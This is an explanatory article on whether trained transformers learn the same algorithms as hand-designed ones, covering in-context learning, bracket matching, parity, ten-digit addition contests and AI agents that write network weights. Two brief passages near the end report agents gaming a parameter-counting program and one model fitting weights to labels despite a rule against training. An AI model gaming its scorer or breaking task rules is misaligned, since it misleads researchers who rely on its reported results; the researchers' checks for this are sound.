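Softmax weakens the match even in a single layer. For small scores s, it weights each example by roughly 1 + s, while the construction needs a weight of s. The extra 1 mixes in a plain average of all the answers. A second head can remove it by subtraction, since (1 + s) − (1 + s′) = s − s′. Von Oswald and colleagues found this correction in the weights of a trained two-headed layer, where the unwanted entries of the two heads almost cancelled. The second head greatly improved the layer's performance, but the layer still did slightly worse than gradient descent. Layer normalisation also made the match worse.

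For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests that softmax transformers may learn kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product with a nonlinear measure of similarity.

The construction also lets every example draw on all the others, including later ones, which the left-to-right attention of language models prevents. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), switching to left-to-right attention turns the construction into online gradient descent, which processes examples one after another. Because its step size never shrinks, it may not reach the best solution.

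### The dispute over language models

Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, though they expected these to explain only part of the process. At about the same time, Dai and colleagues argued more boldly that a GPT-style model with examples in its prompt behaves like one fine-tuned on those examples. They meant gradient descent in a different sense, since fine-tuning adjusts the language model's own weights, whereas the hand-designed layer adjusts a small linear model that exists only implicitly in the activations.

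Dai and colleagues' evidence was that prompting and fine-tuning changed the model's attention layers in similar ways. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison and added a control, a model with random weights that can't learn in context. Over five datasets, the average similarity between the changes in attention outputs was 0.09 for both the trained model and the random one. For attention patterns, it was 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the random one. They also found that the original measure could give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25.

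They also had a more basic objection. When a model processes a prompt, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, but in fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights also depends on the layers after it. When they used a variant in which each layer learns only from its own prediction, the average similarities rose but stayed low, going from 0.10 to 0.17 for outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for patterns.

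Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, questioned whether results about regression apply to language models, because the networks in those experiments had trained only on regression prompts, while language models learn from ordinary text. They also pointed out that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, over 99.99% of the construction's key and query weights would be zero, unlike the real weights. This second point is weaker than it looks, because rotating the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

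Shen and colleagues' argument from order is better. A gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Online gradient descent also depends on order, so this alone doesn't rule out every version of the hypothesis. But when they put eight news-classification examples into ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's predictions varied more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them, even when the fine-tuning method depended on order.

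They also compared the ten words that the model considered most likely after prompting and after fine-tuning. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, as a stand-in for the implicit model, didn't eliminate the difference. They couldn't test every possible part of the network, and concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis.

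A result from 2025 seems at first to revive the idea. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in the weights of its MLP. Suppose that attention outputs a without the examples and a + δ with them, and that the MLP first multiplies this by W. Removing the examples and adding

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

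to W gives the same result. If W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 1, for example, the MLP's first step gives 3 × 3 = 9 with the examples. Without them, W becomes 4.5, and 4.5 × 2 is also 9.

This holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, so it isn't evidence that a model has learned to learn. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but they note that any sequence of additions can be written this way by choosing a suitable loss for each step. Their better evidence is that in transformers trained on linear regression, these implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from real fine-tuning, though this again leaves language models untested.

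Other explanations have gained ground. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "translate into French". *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that Yin and Steinhardt compared the two and found that larger language models rely mainly on function-vector heads to learn from a few examples, and that induction heads may be a precursor during training. A model that recognises a familiar task can retrieve it without fitting anything to the examples.

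Comparing behaviour alone is unlikely to settle whether trained models learn from examples in the prompt by gradient descent. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning resembles both gradient descent and nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. The two are hard to tell apart for the same reason that a single linear layer is also a kernel smoother. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that experiments on in-context learning often reach contradictory conclusions because results depend on details of the set-up.

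By late 2026, people were also asking AI systems to write in-context learning into a language model's weights. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the systems settled on a vector representing the task and a detector that adds it only in the right context. Nobody had told them about such vectors, but most of them mentioned the existing research, so they didn't rediscover the idea independently. Their design still gives researchers a hand-designed mechanism for language models to compare with the gradient step, though a model trained on text may have learned neither.

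## Balanced brackets and parity: constructions that training does not reproduce

In the simplest regression task, training produced almost exactly the weights that a designer had worked out. It has not done so for two classic tasks from theoretical computer science, tracking nested brackets and computing parity. Trained transformers track nested brackets well, but mostly not in the way the best-known construction does. For parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, some constructions work for strings of any length, but ordinary training has produced nothing equally general.

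### Finding the last open bracket

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a partner of the same type and no two pairs cross. "[()]" is balanced and "([)]" is not. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The bounded Dyck language Dyck-(k, D) contains the balanced strings with k types of bracket whose depth never exceeds D. The bound matters little for imitating human language, where clauses rarely nest more than three deep.

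The network reads part of a string and predicts what can come next. Closing brackets are the hard part because each must match the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. An ordinary program would use a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) showed in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that two transformer layers can find the bracket at the top of the stack without storing a stack.

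The first layer computes the depth. A head attends equally to all tokens so far, with a value of +1 for opening brackets and −1 for closing ones, so at position i it outputs d/i, where d is the depth. The rest of the layer removes the division by i and represents the depth as a vector u, which is (D + 2 − d, d) scaled to length 1. Two such vectors have a dot product of 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 otherwise.

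In the second layer, position i gives each position j up to i the score

20D² (u_i·u_j) + j/n + 2o_j

where n is the length of the input and o_j is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The first term favours positions at the same depth, the last favours opening brackets, and j/n breaks ties in favour of the most recent. Here are the scores from the end of the string "( [ ] ( [ ]" with D = 3:

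| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | [ | ] | ( | [ | ] |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Score | 171.7 | 182.3 | 170.0 | 182.7 | 169.0 | 181.0 |

Position 4 has the highest score, so the next closing bracket must be ")". Its margin over position 2 is small, and the construction assumes a head that attends only to the highest-scoring position.

Yao and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens, with eight types of bracket and a maximum depth of ten, and tested them on strings up to twice as long. Networks with at least two layers stayed almost perfect if they received each position i as a single number proportional to i, as in the construction. They failed on the longer strings when they received either of two standard position encodings instead. The construction was therefore a good guide to what the network needed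 as input.

The construction by Yao and colleagues also seemed to describe what happened inside trained networks. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) had found in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* that attention patterns in trained networks looked compatible with a stack, and Yao and colleagues offered their construction as an explanation.

### The balance condition

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether stack-like attention is the norm. They first worked out what all correct two-layer networks must have in common if the first layer's output for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. Unlike in the construction above, that output doesn't include the bracket's position.

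Let o be the first layer's output for an opening bracket and c its output for the partner. Let q and q′ be its outputs for any two closing brackets. The balance condition is

(o − c)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (q − q′) = 0

where W_K and W_Q are the second layer's key and query matrices. In words, an opening bracket and its partner may get different attention scores, but the difference must be the same whichever closing bracket is attending to them. Softmax turns a fixed difference in scores into a fixed ratio of attention. The value vectors can then compensate for this ratio and point in opposite directions, so that every matched pair adds up to zero.

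To see why the condition is necessary, take a string with an unmatched bracket and insert β matched pairs, such as "()()()". They don't affect which closing bracket is correct later on. Suppose that each pair nevertheless added a nonzero vector s to the second layer's sum. The sum would be v + βs, where v comes from the rest of the string. Layer normalisation keeps only the direction of this vector, which approaches the direction of s as β grows. The network would lose v, and with it the type of the unmatched bracket. So s must be zero if the network is to work on strings of every length. (The proof assumes that each bracket contributes something by itself.)

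The condition is also sufficient, given suitable values and a large enough MLP. After the matched pairs cancel, the sum contains only the unmatched opening brackets and a start token. If the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, the MLP can compute the type of the last unmatched bracket from this sum.

Uniform attention meets the condition trivially, because all the scores are equal. In the example string, let r₁ and r₂ be the values of a round opening bracket at depths 1 and 2, and s₂ and s₃ the values of a square one at depths 2 and 3. Each closing bracket gets the negative of its partner's value. The sum is

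r₁ + s₂ − s₂ + r₂ + s₃ − s₃ = r₁ + r₂

The current depth is 2, so the MLP checks for r₂ or s₂, finds r₂ and predicts ")". The stack-like head gave the same answer, but here the attention pattern contains no trace of the brackets' structure. Wen and colleagues proved that such a network can handle strings of any length without a position encoding. It needs the start token, because otherwise the +1s in "(" and "((" would have the same average. When they kept the attention uniform and trained the other weights, accuracy exceeded 99%.

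### What trained bracket networks do

Training might still produce the stack more often than other solutions. To find out, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 tokens, with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of four. Every network predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings like those in training, but most of the second-layer attention patterns did not look like a stack.

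The patterns also depended heavily on the random starting weights. Wen and colleagues measured the squared difference between the attention patterns of 40 networks on the same string. It averaged 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random. They also fixed the first layer by hand, in one version using the depth vectors from Yao and colleagues' construction, and again most of the learned patterns didn't resemble a stack. This is weaker evidence, though, because the second layer received only bracket types and depths. Without positions, it couldn't always identify the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, as the head in Yao and colleagues' construction does. With a one-hot first layer, the average difference between runs fell to 0.24, though changing the learning rate still changed the pattern.

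These results are strong evidence against reading a network's algorithm from its attention patterns. They are weaker evidence about which algorithm the networks use instead, because Wen and colleagues didn't trace the computation through the values and the MLP. Other researchers have extracted a bracket-counting program from a trained network. A single weight matrix is no more reliable than an attention pattern for identifying the algorithm. Wen and colleagues proved that setting some of a large random transformer's weights to zero can make it approximate either of two quite different networks, with a chosen weight matrix identical in both pruned versions.

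The balance condition was also useful in training. On strings of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times as long as those in training, the networks did much worse, and those that violated the condition more tended to do worse still. Wen and colleagues therefore put a block of nested, fully matched brackets in front of a string during training and penalised any change in the network's predictions for the string itself. Networks trained this way were better balanced and more accurate on long strings. The penalty encourages only a property that every fully general solution of this kind must have, so it doesn't force the network towards one designer's choice, such as a stack.

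### An exact transformer for parity

Parity is exclusive-or extended to any number of bits. A plain network can compute it for strings of one fixed length by extending the counting network, with one neuron for each possible number of ones. Parity is awkward for attention because flipping any one bit reverses the answer, but a head that averages over n tokens gives each bit only about 1/n of the influence.

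Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, nevertheless set the weights of a two-layer transformer that is right for strings of any length. Its input begins with a start token at position 0. If there are n tokens in all and k of them are ones, the network works as follows:

1. A head in the first layer attends equally to all tokens and writes k/n into the residual stream. It also writes 1/n, the start token's share of the attention.
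2. Each position i receives i/n from its position encoding. The first MLP computes relu(k − i − 1) − 2·relu(k − i) + relu(k − i + 1), all divided by n. This is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else, so it marks the position whose number equals the count.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives a positive number if the marked position is odd and a negative number if it is even.

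For the string "101", n is 4 and k is 2:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The three neurons, times n | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mark, times n | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The mark is at an even position, so the output is negative and the parity is even. The token at the marked position is irrelevant.

When n is even, the final output is

s = (−1)^(k+1) · 2 tanh(c) / n²

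where c sets how strongly the two heads prefer their positions. The sign is always right, but for 999 bits s is at most two millionths, so the network assigns the right answer a probability barely above one half. Layer normalisation can magnify s as much as desired, provided that it divides by the exact spread of the activations. Real implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the confidence then shrinks again as strings get longer.

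Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings as their construction, and then tried many other settings. None learned parity. To see why their own solution was hard to find, they varied the single weight that computes k/n, whose correct value is 1. The loss swung rapidly up and down on both sides of that value, which gives gradient descent little guidance. It swings because small changes in the weight change which position the network marks. If a string has 500 ones and the weight is 1.002, the network marks position 501 and gives the wrong answer. At 1.004 it marks position 502 and is right again.

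The construction has some awkward features. For example, it relies on i/n, which a model that reads from left to right can't compute before it knows the length of the string. Later designers removed such features one at a time. The three-layer network in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) uses position encodings that don't depend on the length, but every token must be able to attend to every other. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) needed four layers to remove all the awkward features together. Their network uses ordinary softmax and no layer normalisation, and it works with or without left-to-right attention. They also proved that one layer is never enough, so two is the minimum. These results establish only that suitable weights exist, and the trouble with training has a more general cause.

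### Why the loss is so steep

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the difficulty to parity's high average sensitivity. This standard measure is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all strings of length n. It is n for parity, about √n for whether ones are in the majority, and 1 for the value of the first bit.

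Their main theorem concerns what happens when every weight in a transformer changes slightly in a random direction. For outputs of +1 and −1, the average squared change in the output on very long strings is at least

(average sensitivity) / n

minus a term that is tiny for wide networks. This holds however small the change in the weights is, as long as the strings are long enough. For parity the bound is about 1, which is also the error of a network that ignores its input and always outputs 0. For majority and the first bit, the bound goes to zero as n grows.

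The reason is that attention gives each bit little influence. For every bit to be able to change the answer, a transformer must magnify tiny differences, either with large weights or with layer normalisation that divides by a number close to zero. The second method is so sensitive to the weights that a small random change to them usually destroys much of the magnification. So the weights that compute parity on long strings lie in very narrow valleys of the loss.

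Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on one length at a time, from 4 to 30 bits. Transformers can learn parity under these conditions, though the researchers discarded the runs that failed. For parity, the valleys in the loss became steeper as the strings got longer, while for the other functions they stayed far shallower and changed little. When the network learned parity on 25 bits, the steepness rose sharply just as the loss fell.

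Trained bracket networks learn a good solution that isn't the designer's. The failure with parity is different, because the networks learn solutions for the lengths they have seen, and a network even slightly off a general solution will fail once the strings are long enough.

The theorem describes the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes through it, so it doesn't strictly prove that gradient descent must fail. It also applies only in the limit of very long strings, and to transformers without left-to-right attention. The best evidence for it beyond those conditions is that it correctly predicts an easy workaround, which is to let the network write down the parity after each bit. Each step then depends only on the last result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that this kept the valleys shallow even for strings of about 300 bits.

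### Programs that the training data can and cannot specify

Steepness doesn't tell us which of several parity algorithms a network will learn. The compiler *ALTA* was built partly for questions of this kind. It implements loops by using the same layer repeatedly, and it writes the MLP as a list of if-then rules with one hidden neuron per rule. ALTA's designers wrote three programs for parity:

- *Sequential (relative)* passes a running parity along the string, one position per layer. Each position looks one place to its left. If the neighbour has finished, it combines the neighbour's parity with its own bit. On "101", the stored values go from 1, 0, 1 to 1, 1, 1 and then to 1, 1, 0, and the last value is the answer.
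- *Sequential (absolute)* does the same but finds the neighbour by its position number.
- *Sum and modulo* counts all the ones with a single attention head, then looks up whether that count is odd.

All three programs work on long strings when compiled in full. But training data may not determine every part of a program. The ALTA paper therefore deletes whatever a program never uses on the training strings, and checks whether the remaining "minimal" program still works on new ones. If training strings have at most 20 bits, the absolute program loses its position numbers above 20 and the sum and modulo program loses its table entries for more than 20 ones, but the relative program keeps everything it needs for longer strings.

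They also proved a link to training, using the sum of the MLP's loss on the program's intermediate steps and a small penalty on large weights. If the rules are minimal, slightly changing any one compiled weight increases this total. If they aren't, some nonzero weight has no effect on the errors, and the penalty alone pushes it towards zero.

To test the idea, they trained MLPs to reproduce each program's intermediate values on strings of up to 20 bits, while the compiler supplied the other weights. They also trained ordinary transformers on questions and answers alone, in eight configurations. The table in *ALTA* includes these accuracies:

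| Training | Up to 20 bits | 21 to 40 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the steps of sequential (relative) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| On the steps of sequential (absolute) | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| On the steps of sum and modulo | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| On answers only, best configuration | 100% | 65% | 52% |

The minimal programs correctly predicted which supervised networks would generalise. Supervising the intermediate steps produced a general solution, but only when those steps came from the right program. This task was also easier than learning parity from scratch, because the attention heads and the encoding of every variable were already in place.

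Without the intermediate steps, no configuration learned the sequential algorithm. One had 40 layers with shared weights and relative positions, enough to run the algorithm on all the test strings, but scored 54% on the longer ones. The networks with relative positions partly generalised to longer strings, but only when the number of ones was familiar from training. When there were more ones, they gave the same answer for nearly every string. A network using the sum and modulo algorithm would fail in much the same way. The ALTA paper infers from the answers that the networks used this algorithm, but does not look for a count inside them.

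The minimal relative program has only 7 rules, while sum and modulo has 31. One conjecture about length generalisation is that transformers favour short programs. If so, the number of ALTA rules is the wrong measure of shortness. The number of layers fits better, since sum and modulo needs just one. Something similar happened on SCAN, a set of tasks that turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions. An ALTA program solved every example but needed up to 512 layers. Trained transformers generalised poorly, and adding layers, up to a total of 512, didn't help.

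### Using a construction as a yardstick

A construction can also help predict learning even when nobody expects training to reproduce it. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) use the fact that any function of a string of bits is a weighted sum of parities, each taken over some subset of the bits. They call the size of the largest subset the degree and the number of subsets the sparsity. Parity over a whole string has a sparsity of 1 but the highest possible degree.

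Lintilhac and Shaikh's hand-designed transformer assigns each subset of bits a position that attends equally to the bits in that subset. An MLP turns the average into a parity, and a second attention layer adds up the parities with the right weights. They proved that the steepness of the loss around this network grows at most in proportion to ωD³, where ω is the sparsity and D is the degree.

They then assume that training finds *some* network that fits the training data, with weights no larger and a loss no steeper than the construction's. PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems that limit the error on new inputs for networks that tolerate small changes to their weights. Under this assumption, an error limit calculated for the hand-designed network also applies to the trained one, whatever algorithm the trained network implements.

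The assumption held comfortably in their tests. For functions of degree 1 to 5, the trained networks' weights and steepness were around a hundred times lower than the construction's. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with the degree, and faster still with more subsets, as the bound predicts. They could not get training to converge above degree 5.

The bound is less impressive as a numerical guarantee. For one family of functions of 20 bits, the fully proved version needs about two billion training examples before it guarantees anything useful, although only about a million strings of that length exist. A version that replaces part of the proof with measurements needs 8,192 examples. For parity, the bound gets exponentially worse with length if the network must answer in one pass, but only linearly worse if it can use intermediate steps. However, the bound is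 only an upper limit on the error, so a weak guarantee doesn't show that learning will fail. The case that one-pass parity is hard therefore still rests mainly on Hahn and Rofin and on the many failed attempts to learn it.

Lintilhac and Shaikh also looked inside some small trained networks with a simplified version of their architecture. The attention weights often picked out the right subsets of bits, and in one example the MLP's output rose and fell with the count, as it does in the designed network. They stress that such close matches are rare and that many learned solutions work differently.

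Lintilhac and Shaikh suggest trying the same method on Dyck-(k, D), to see how steepness depends on the number of bracket types and the maximum depth. This would be a demanding test because, as they acknowledge, their bound may be loose if a trained network uses a mechanism whose steepness grows differently from the construction's, and Wen and colleagues found that trained bracket networks vary widely in how they attend. Measuring the steepness of those networks alongside the stack-like one would show whether a single construction can be the standard of comparison for all of them.

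## Ten-digit addition: weights set by hand, by training and by AI agents

Ordinary addition allows a more even comparison of hand-set and trained weights than parity does, because both methods can produce a working network. Since early 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos has run AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It grew out of a test in which two coding agents got the same prompt to train such a network. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters (the separate numbers a network stores), and Codex produced one with 1,644.

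Entries must use attention and write the answer one digit at a time, reading back each digit they have written. The surrounding code must be generic enough to run a different task if someone swapped the weights. The test is 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases, including the longest possible carries.

AdderBoard ranks hand-coded and trained networks separately. In the trained category, a general-purpose learning algorithm has to find the weights. On the April 2026 leaderboard, the smallest hand-coded network had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, both with perfect scores. Designers have reported smaller networks that were not listed, including a hand-coded one with 5 parameters and a trained one with 57.

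### A hand-coded adder without carries

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains a 36-parameter network from the designer's point of view. The network computes the whole sum as a single number and then reads off its digits, instead of adding column by column and carrying, as people usually do.

1. Aligning: the numbers have leading zeros, so they always have the same length. An attention head gives each digit its place value by measuring how far it is from the last marker (the start token, the plus sign or the equals sign). The head uses ALiBi, a position scheme that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. With the right slope, attention to the marker falls tenfold with every step, which produces descending powers of ten. Each marker restarts the series, so matching digits in the two numbers get the same place value.
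2. Adding: the network multiplies each digit by its place value, and another head averages the results over all tokens so far. The average is the sum divided by a number that depends on the length. As in the parity construction, the network computes the same fraction separately. It then scales the other side of the next step's comparison by it, so it never has to undo the division.
3. Writing the answer: the equals sign has a negative value, so digits already written count as negative. The running sum is therefore always the amount still to be written. If this remainder is R and the current place value is P, the network picks the digit d that makes |R/P − (d + ½)| smallest, which is the whole part of R/P.

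For a two-digit version adding 57 and 68, the last step goes like this:

| Place value P | Remainder R | R/P | Nearest d + ½ | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 or 5.5 | 5 |

The final digit is a tie, so the design has to round up there. No part of the network computes a carry, because the units add up to 15 and the running sum already includes the extra ten.

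Ordinary softmax would distort the powers of ten, because it divides each attention score by a total that also shrinks with distance. The designer adds 1 to that total and lowers all the scores by 30, which keeps the total almost exactly 1 and makes the decay almost perfectly exponential.

The network also uses 64-bit numbers, because a sum can have eleven digits and the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning hold only about seven. The designer doubts that a transformer could learn this solution, partly because almost nobody trains at 64-bit precision and partly because the huge output scores would probably make training unstable.

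### What counts as a parameter

Papailiopoulos counts each distinct parameter value once, however many times the network reuses it, and leaves out fixed sinusoidal position encodings. Contestants therefore gain by putting as much of the algorithm as possible into reused values and fixed encodings. For example, if matching digits are 11 tokens apart, a wave that repeats every 11 tokens has the same value at both. Several entries use such a wave to align the digits without adding to their parameter count.

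The 36-parameter adder gets its powers of ten from the ALiBi slope, which its designer admits should arguably count as a parameter. By the designer's reckoning, the network has 95 parameters if every non-zero weight counts, and 36 if identity matrices don't. Reusing part of the digit embedding would reduce the count to 28. With other changes to the architecture, and without counting embeddings, it would be about 12. These counts also don't reflect precision, since a 64-bit number counts the same as a 32-bit one.

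Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a separate contest for trained adders. Its stricter counting rule also includes frozen values and most stored constants, though shared values still count only once.

Ganesan (2026) reports in *Infinity Machine* that by October 2026 the hand-coded record was either 6 or 10 parameters, depending on the rules. At this size, the ranking depends on the counting rules as much as on the design. Ganesan's research agent then designed a 5-parameter adder in eight minutes, for $1.05. The adder uses one attention layer with a wave of period 11, computes carries from the digits it has already output, and passed all 10,010 tests. In the next session, an agent gamed the program that counts parameters.

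### Training an adder with 57 parameters

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes how a trained adder shrank from 242 parameters to 57 in twelve steps, with help from Claude. Zarechnev looked for patterns in each trained network and built them into the next one. One network had learned to place the ten digits along an ellipse whose two axes differed by only 0.5%, so the next used a circle, which saved a parameter. Another had a row of weights near zero, which Zarechnev removed. A trick for telling queries from keys came from a hand-coded entry.

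The final network learns all 57 values from a random start, but much of the solution is built into Zarechnev's design. Three of the values place all ten digits along an arc that covers only about a fifth of a circle, so it doesn't wrap round like the circles in modular addition. The count of 57 leaves out ten frozen values, which Paradigm's rules would probably include.

This network reads the numbers and writes the answer lowest digit first, which makes carrying easier. If the previous column has input digits x and y and answer digit z, then x + y − z is 9 or 10 when there was a carry and −1 or 0 when there wasn't, so one threshold is enough to detect the carry. It is unclear whether the network uses this method. Zarechnev writes in one place that it must predict carries from the input digits, and in another that it learned to pass them along through its own answer. Changing an answer digit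 after the network writes it, then checking whether the next digit changes, would help settle this.

Long carries are hard to learn because they are rare. A column passes on a carry from the column to its right without producing one itself only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Random pairs of numbers therefore almost never contain a chain of carries like the one in 9,999,999,999 + 1.

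Zarechnev at first used training data in which 30% of the examples had many carries, and removed those examples once the network got over 90% of digits right. Accuracy then dropped, the examples were restored, and the cycle repeated. In the new schedule, the share of these examples starts at 80% and falls to zero at a fixed pace, regardless of accuracy. For the smaller networks, it falls between steps 15,000 and 45,000, according to evindor's *MicroAdder* code repository.

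Zarechnev reports that this raised the share of successful runs from about 10%, for a 75-parameter network on the old schedule, to 100% (three out of three), for a 74-parameter network on the new one. The improvement is probably real, since a method that works 10% of the time has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding three times in a row. But a method that works two-thirds of the time has about a 30% chance, so the true rate could be well below 100%. For the 57-parameter network, Zarechnev lists only one starting seed known to work.

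### What the gap between the categories means

Zarechnev compares the 57 trained parameters with hand-coded adders of 36 to 40, and attributes the difference to the solution not being known in advance. Training needs about 1.4 times as many parameters in that comparison, and over six times as many on the April leaderboard. Much of the larger difference comes from contestants finding smaller hand-coded designs, which has nothing to do with training.

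Both records are only upper limits on the smallest possible network. The AdderBoard page still lists a sharp drop in accuracy below about 800 parameters, which several early contestants ran into. Trained adders are now less than a tenth of that size, so the drop came from the architectures people tried, not from gradient descent. Zarechnev also found that sharing one set of normalisation weights across the network failed with six dimensions but worked with five. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a design can't be learned.

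The gap shows that people can write adders smaller than any they have managed to train. The hand-coded and trained adders also differ in design and precision, so measuring what gradient descent contributes to the gap would require training the hand-coded architectures from random weights at the same precision and recording how often this works.

### How trained adders add

In *Understanding addition in transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) analyzed a one-layer transformer trained on addition. It had split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. This makes sense because the last digit never receives a carry and the first is only a carry. By contrast, the 36-parameter adder computes every digit of the answer from one running sum.

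Training can also produce something closer to the running sum. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu first worked out a solution by hand. It adds the digits in each column and combines the totals of three neighbouring columns with weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If the totals are 6, 9 and 10, for example, the result is 6 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 7, which includes the carry without a separate step. Liu then trained a network with 181 parameters, and its first layer learned weights in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, with similar weights for the two numbers being added.

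Here, the trained weights in one layer resemble the designer's, apart from their scale. But Liu had made this solution easy to find by replacing attention, which Liu considers badly suited to the task, with a short sliding window, and by giving the network digits as plain numbers instead of tokens.

Liu estimates that the hand-made version would be 99.5% accurate, enough to pass AdderBoard's threshold, but this seems to be the accuracy per digit. A digit goes wrong when the two columns to its right both add up to 9 and a carry arrives from further right, which happens about 0.5% of the time. Accuracy on whole ten-digit sums would be about 96%.

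### Agents that write weights

In November 2026, agents moved on from addition to a wide range of tasks. Kundu (2026) recounts in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that Takehi and colleagues at MIT had given GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked it to read, repair or write them, which they called weight-space programming. Mehta and colleagues added the requirement that a person be able to understand the result.

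In experiments by Mehta and colleagues, an agent starts with a small blank transformer and writes code that sets its weights. It sees its accuracy on 200 examples, revises the code, and repeats this 30 to 50 times. The rules forbid training, but nothing prevents the agent from doing it. The researchers therefore reran the code afterwards on altered data, since weights that changed might have been fitted to the examples. They found a run in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had fitted weights to the labels.

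The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, usually solved an algorithmic task in the first tenth of its attempts and spent the rest shrinking the network. Its smallest exact networks had a median of 166 parameters. Sonnet and the smaller Haiku solved nearly all the same tasks, but their smallest exact networks were far larger, with medians of 41,600 and 100,000 parameters.

For multiplication, Opus used much the same idea as the 36-parameter adder. The network computes the product as one number, subtracts the digits already written, and takes the integer part of what remains. To find a number's smallest prime factor, Opus assigned one neuron to each of the 65 primes up to 316. A neuron is active if its prime divides the number, and active neurons suppress those for larger primes.

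A smaller network can be harder to understand, although the instructions suggested using the number of parameters as a rough guide to interpretability. The multiplication network, for example, makes softmax behave like an exponential function by adding an enormous constant to the denominator, and it breaks if the numbers are stored in 32 bits. A larger network that followed the method taught in school might be easier to understand.

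### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

Mehta and colleagues also tested whether a short description captures how a network works. Claude Opus 5.5 described the best network for each task in at most 200 words, and a new session rebuilt the network from that text alone. The new session had never seen the original, so this is close to the stricter test that the hand-built curve detectors lacked.

On the 13 algorithmic tasks, all the rebuilt networks scored 100%. So did control networks built without any description, because the agent already knew how to solve the tasks, so accuracy is no evidence that the description helped. The two groups differed only in size. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, and the control networks had 2,043 times as many. But the control sessions had no instruction to keep their networks small, which may explain some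 of this difference. Control sessions given a target parameter count but no description would separate the effect of the description from the effect of the size target.

The language tasks provide better evidence because the networks make mistakes on them, and a rebuilt copy should make the same mistakes. The original's mistakes had a correlation of 0.74 with the copy's, compared with 0.51 for the control. These descriptions evidently captured something particular to each network, beyond what all sensible attempts at the task have in common.

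A more complicated program lost more of its performance when it was rebuilt from a short summary. Mehta and colleagues had an agent write an 865-line image-processing network, and used its outputs to predict brain activity in people looking at photographs. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.488 with the recorded activity, while copies rebuilt from a 185-word summary reached 0.451. A standard model based on Gabor filters reached 0.430, so the copies kept only about a third of the original's improvement over that model.

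The test is also limited because the describing agent read the code that sets the weights, not just the weights. The test therefore shows that a network has a usable short description, but not that someone who had only its weights could find one. The same model also wrote the description and rebuilt the network, so a phrase too vague for a person might be enough for another session of that model.

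### Where hand design runs out

The agents did much worse on language, for which nobody knows a complete algorithm. Mehta and colleagues gave them four tasks: sorting questions by type, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting paraphrases. Opus did clearly better than a baseline of always giving the most common answer on the first three tasks, but worse than that baseline on paraphrases.

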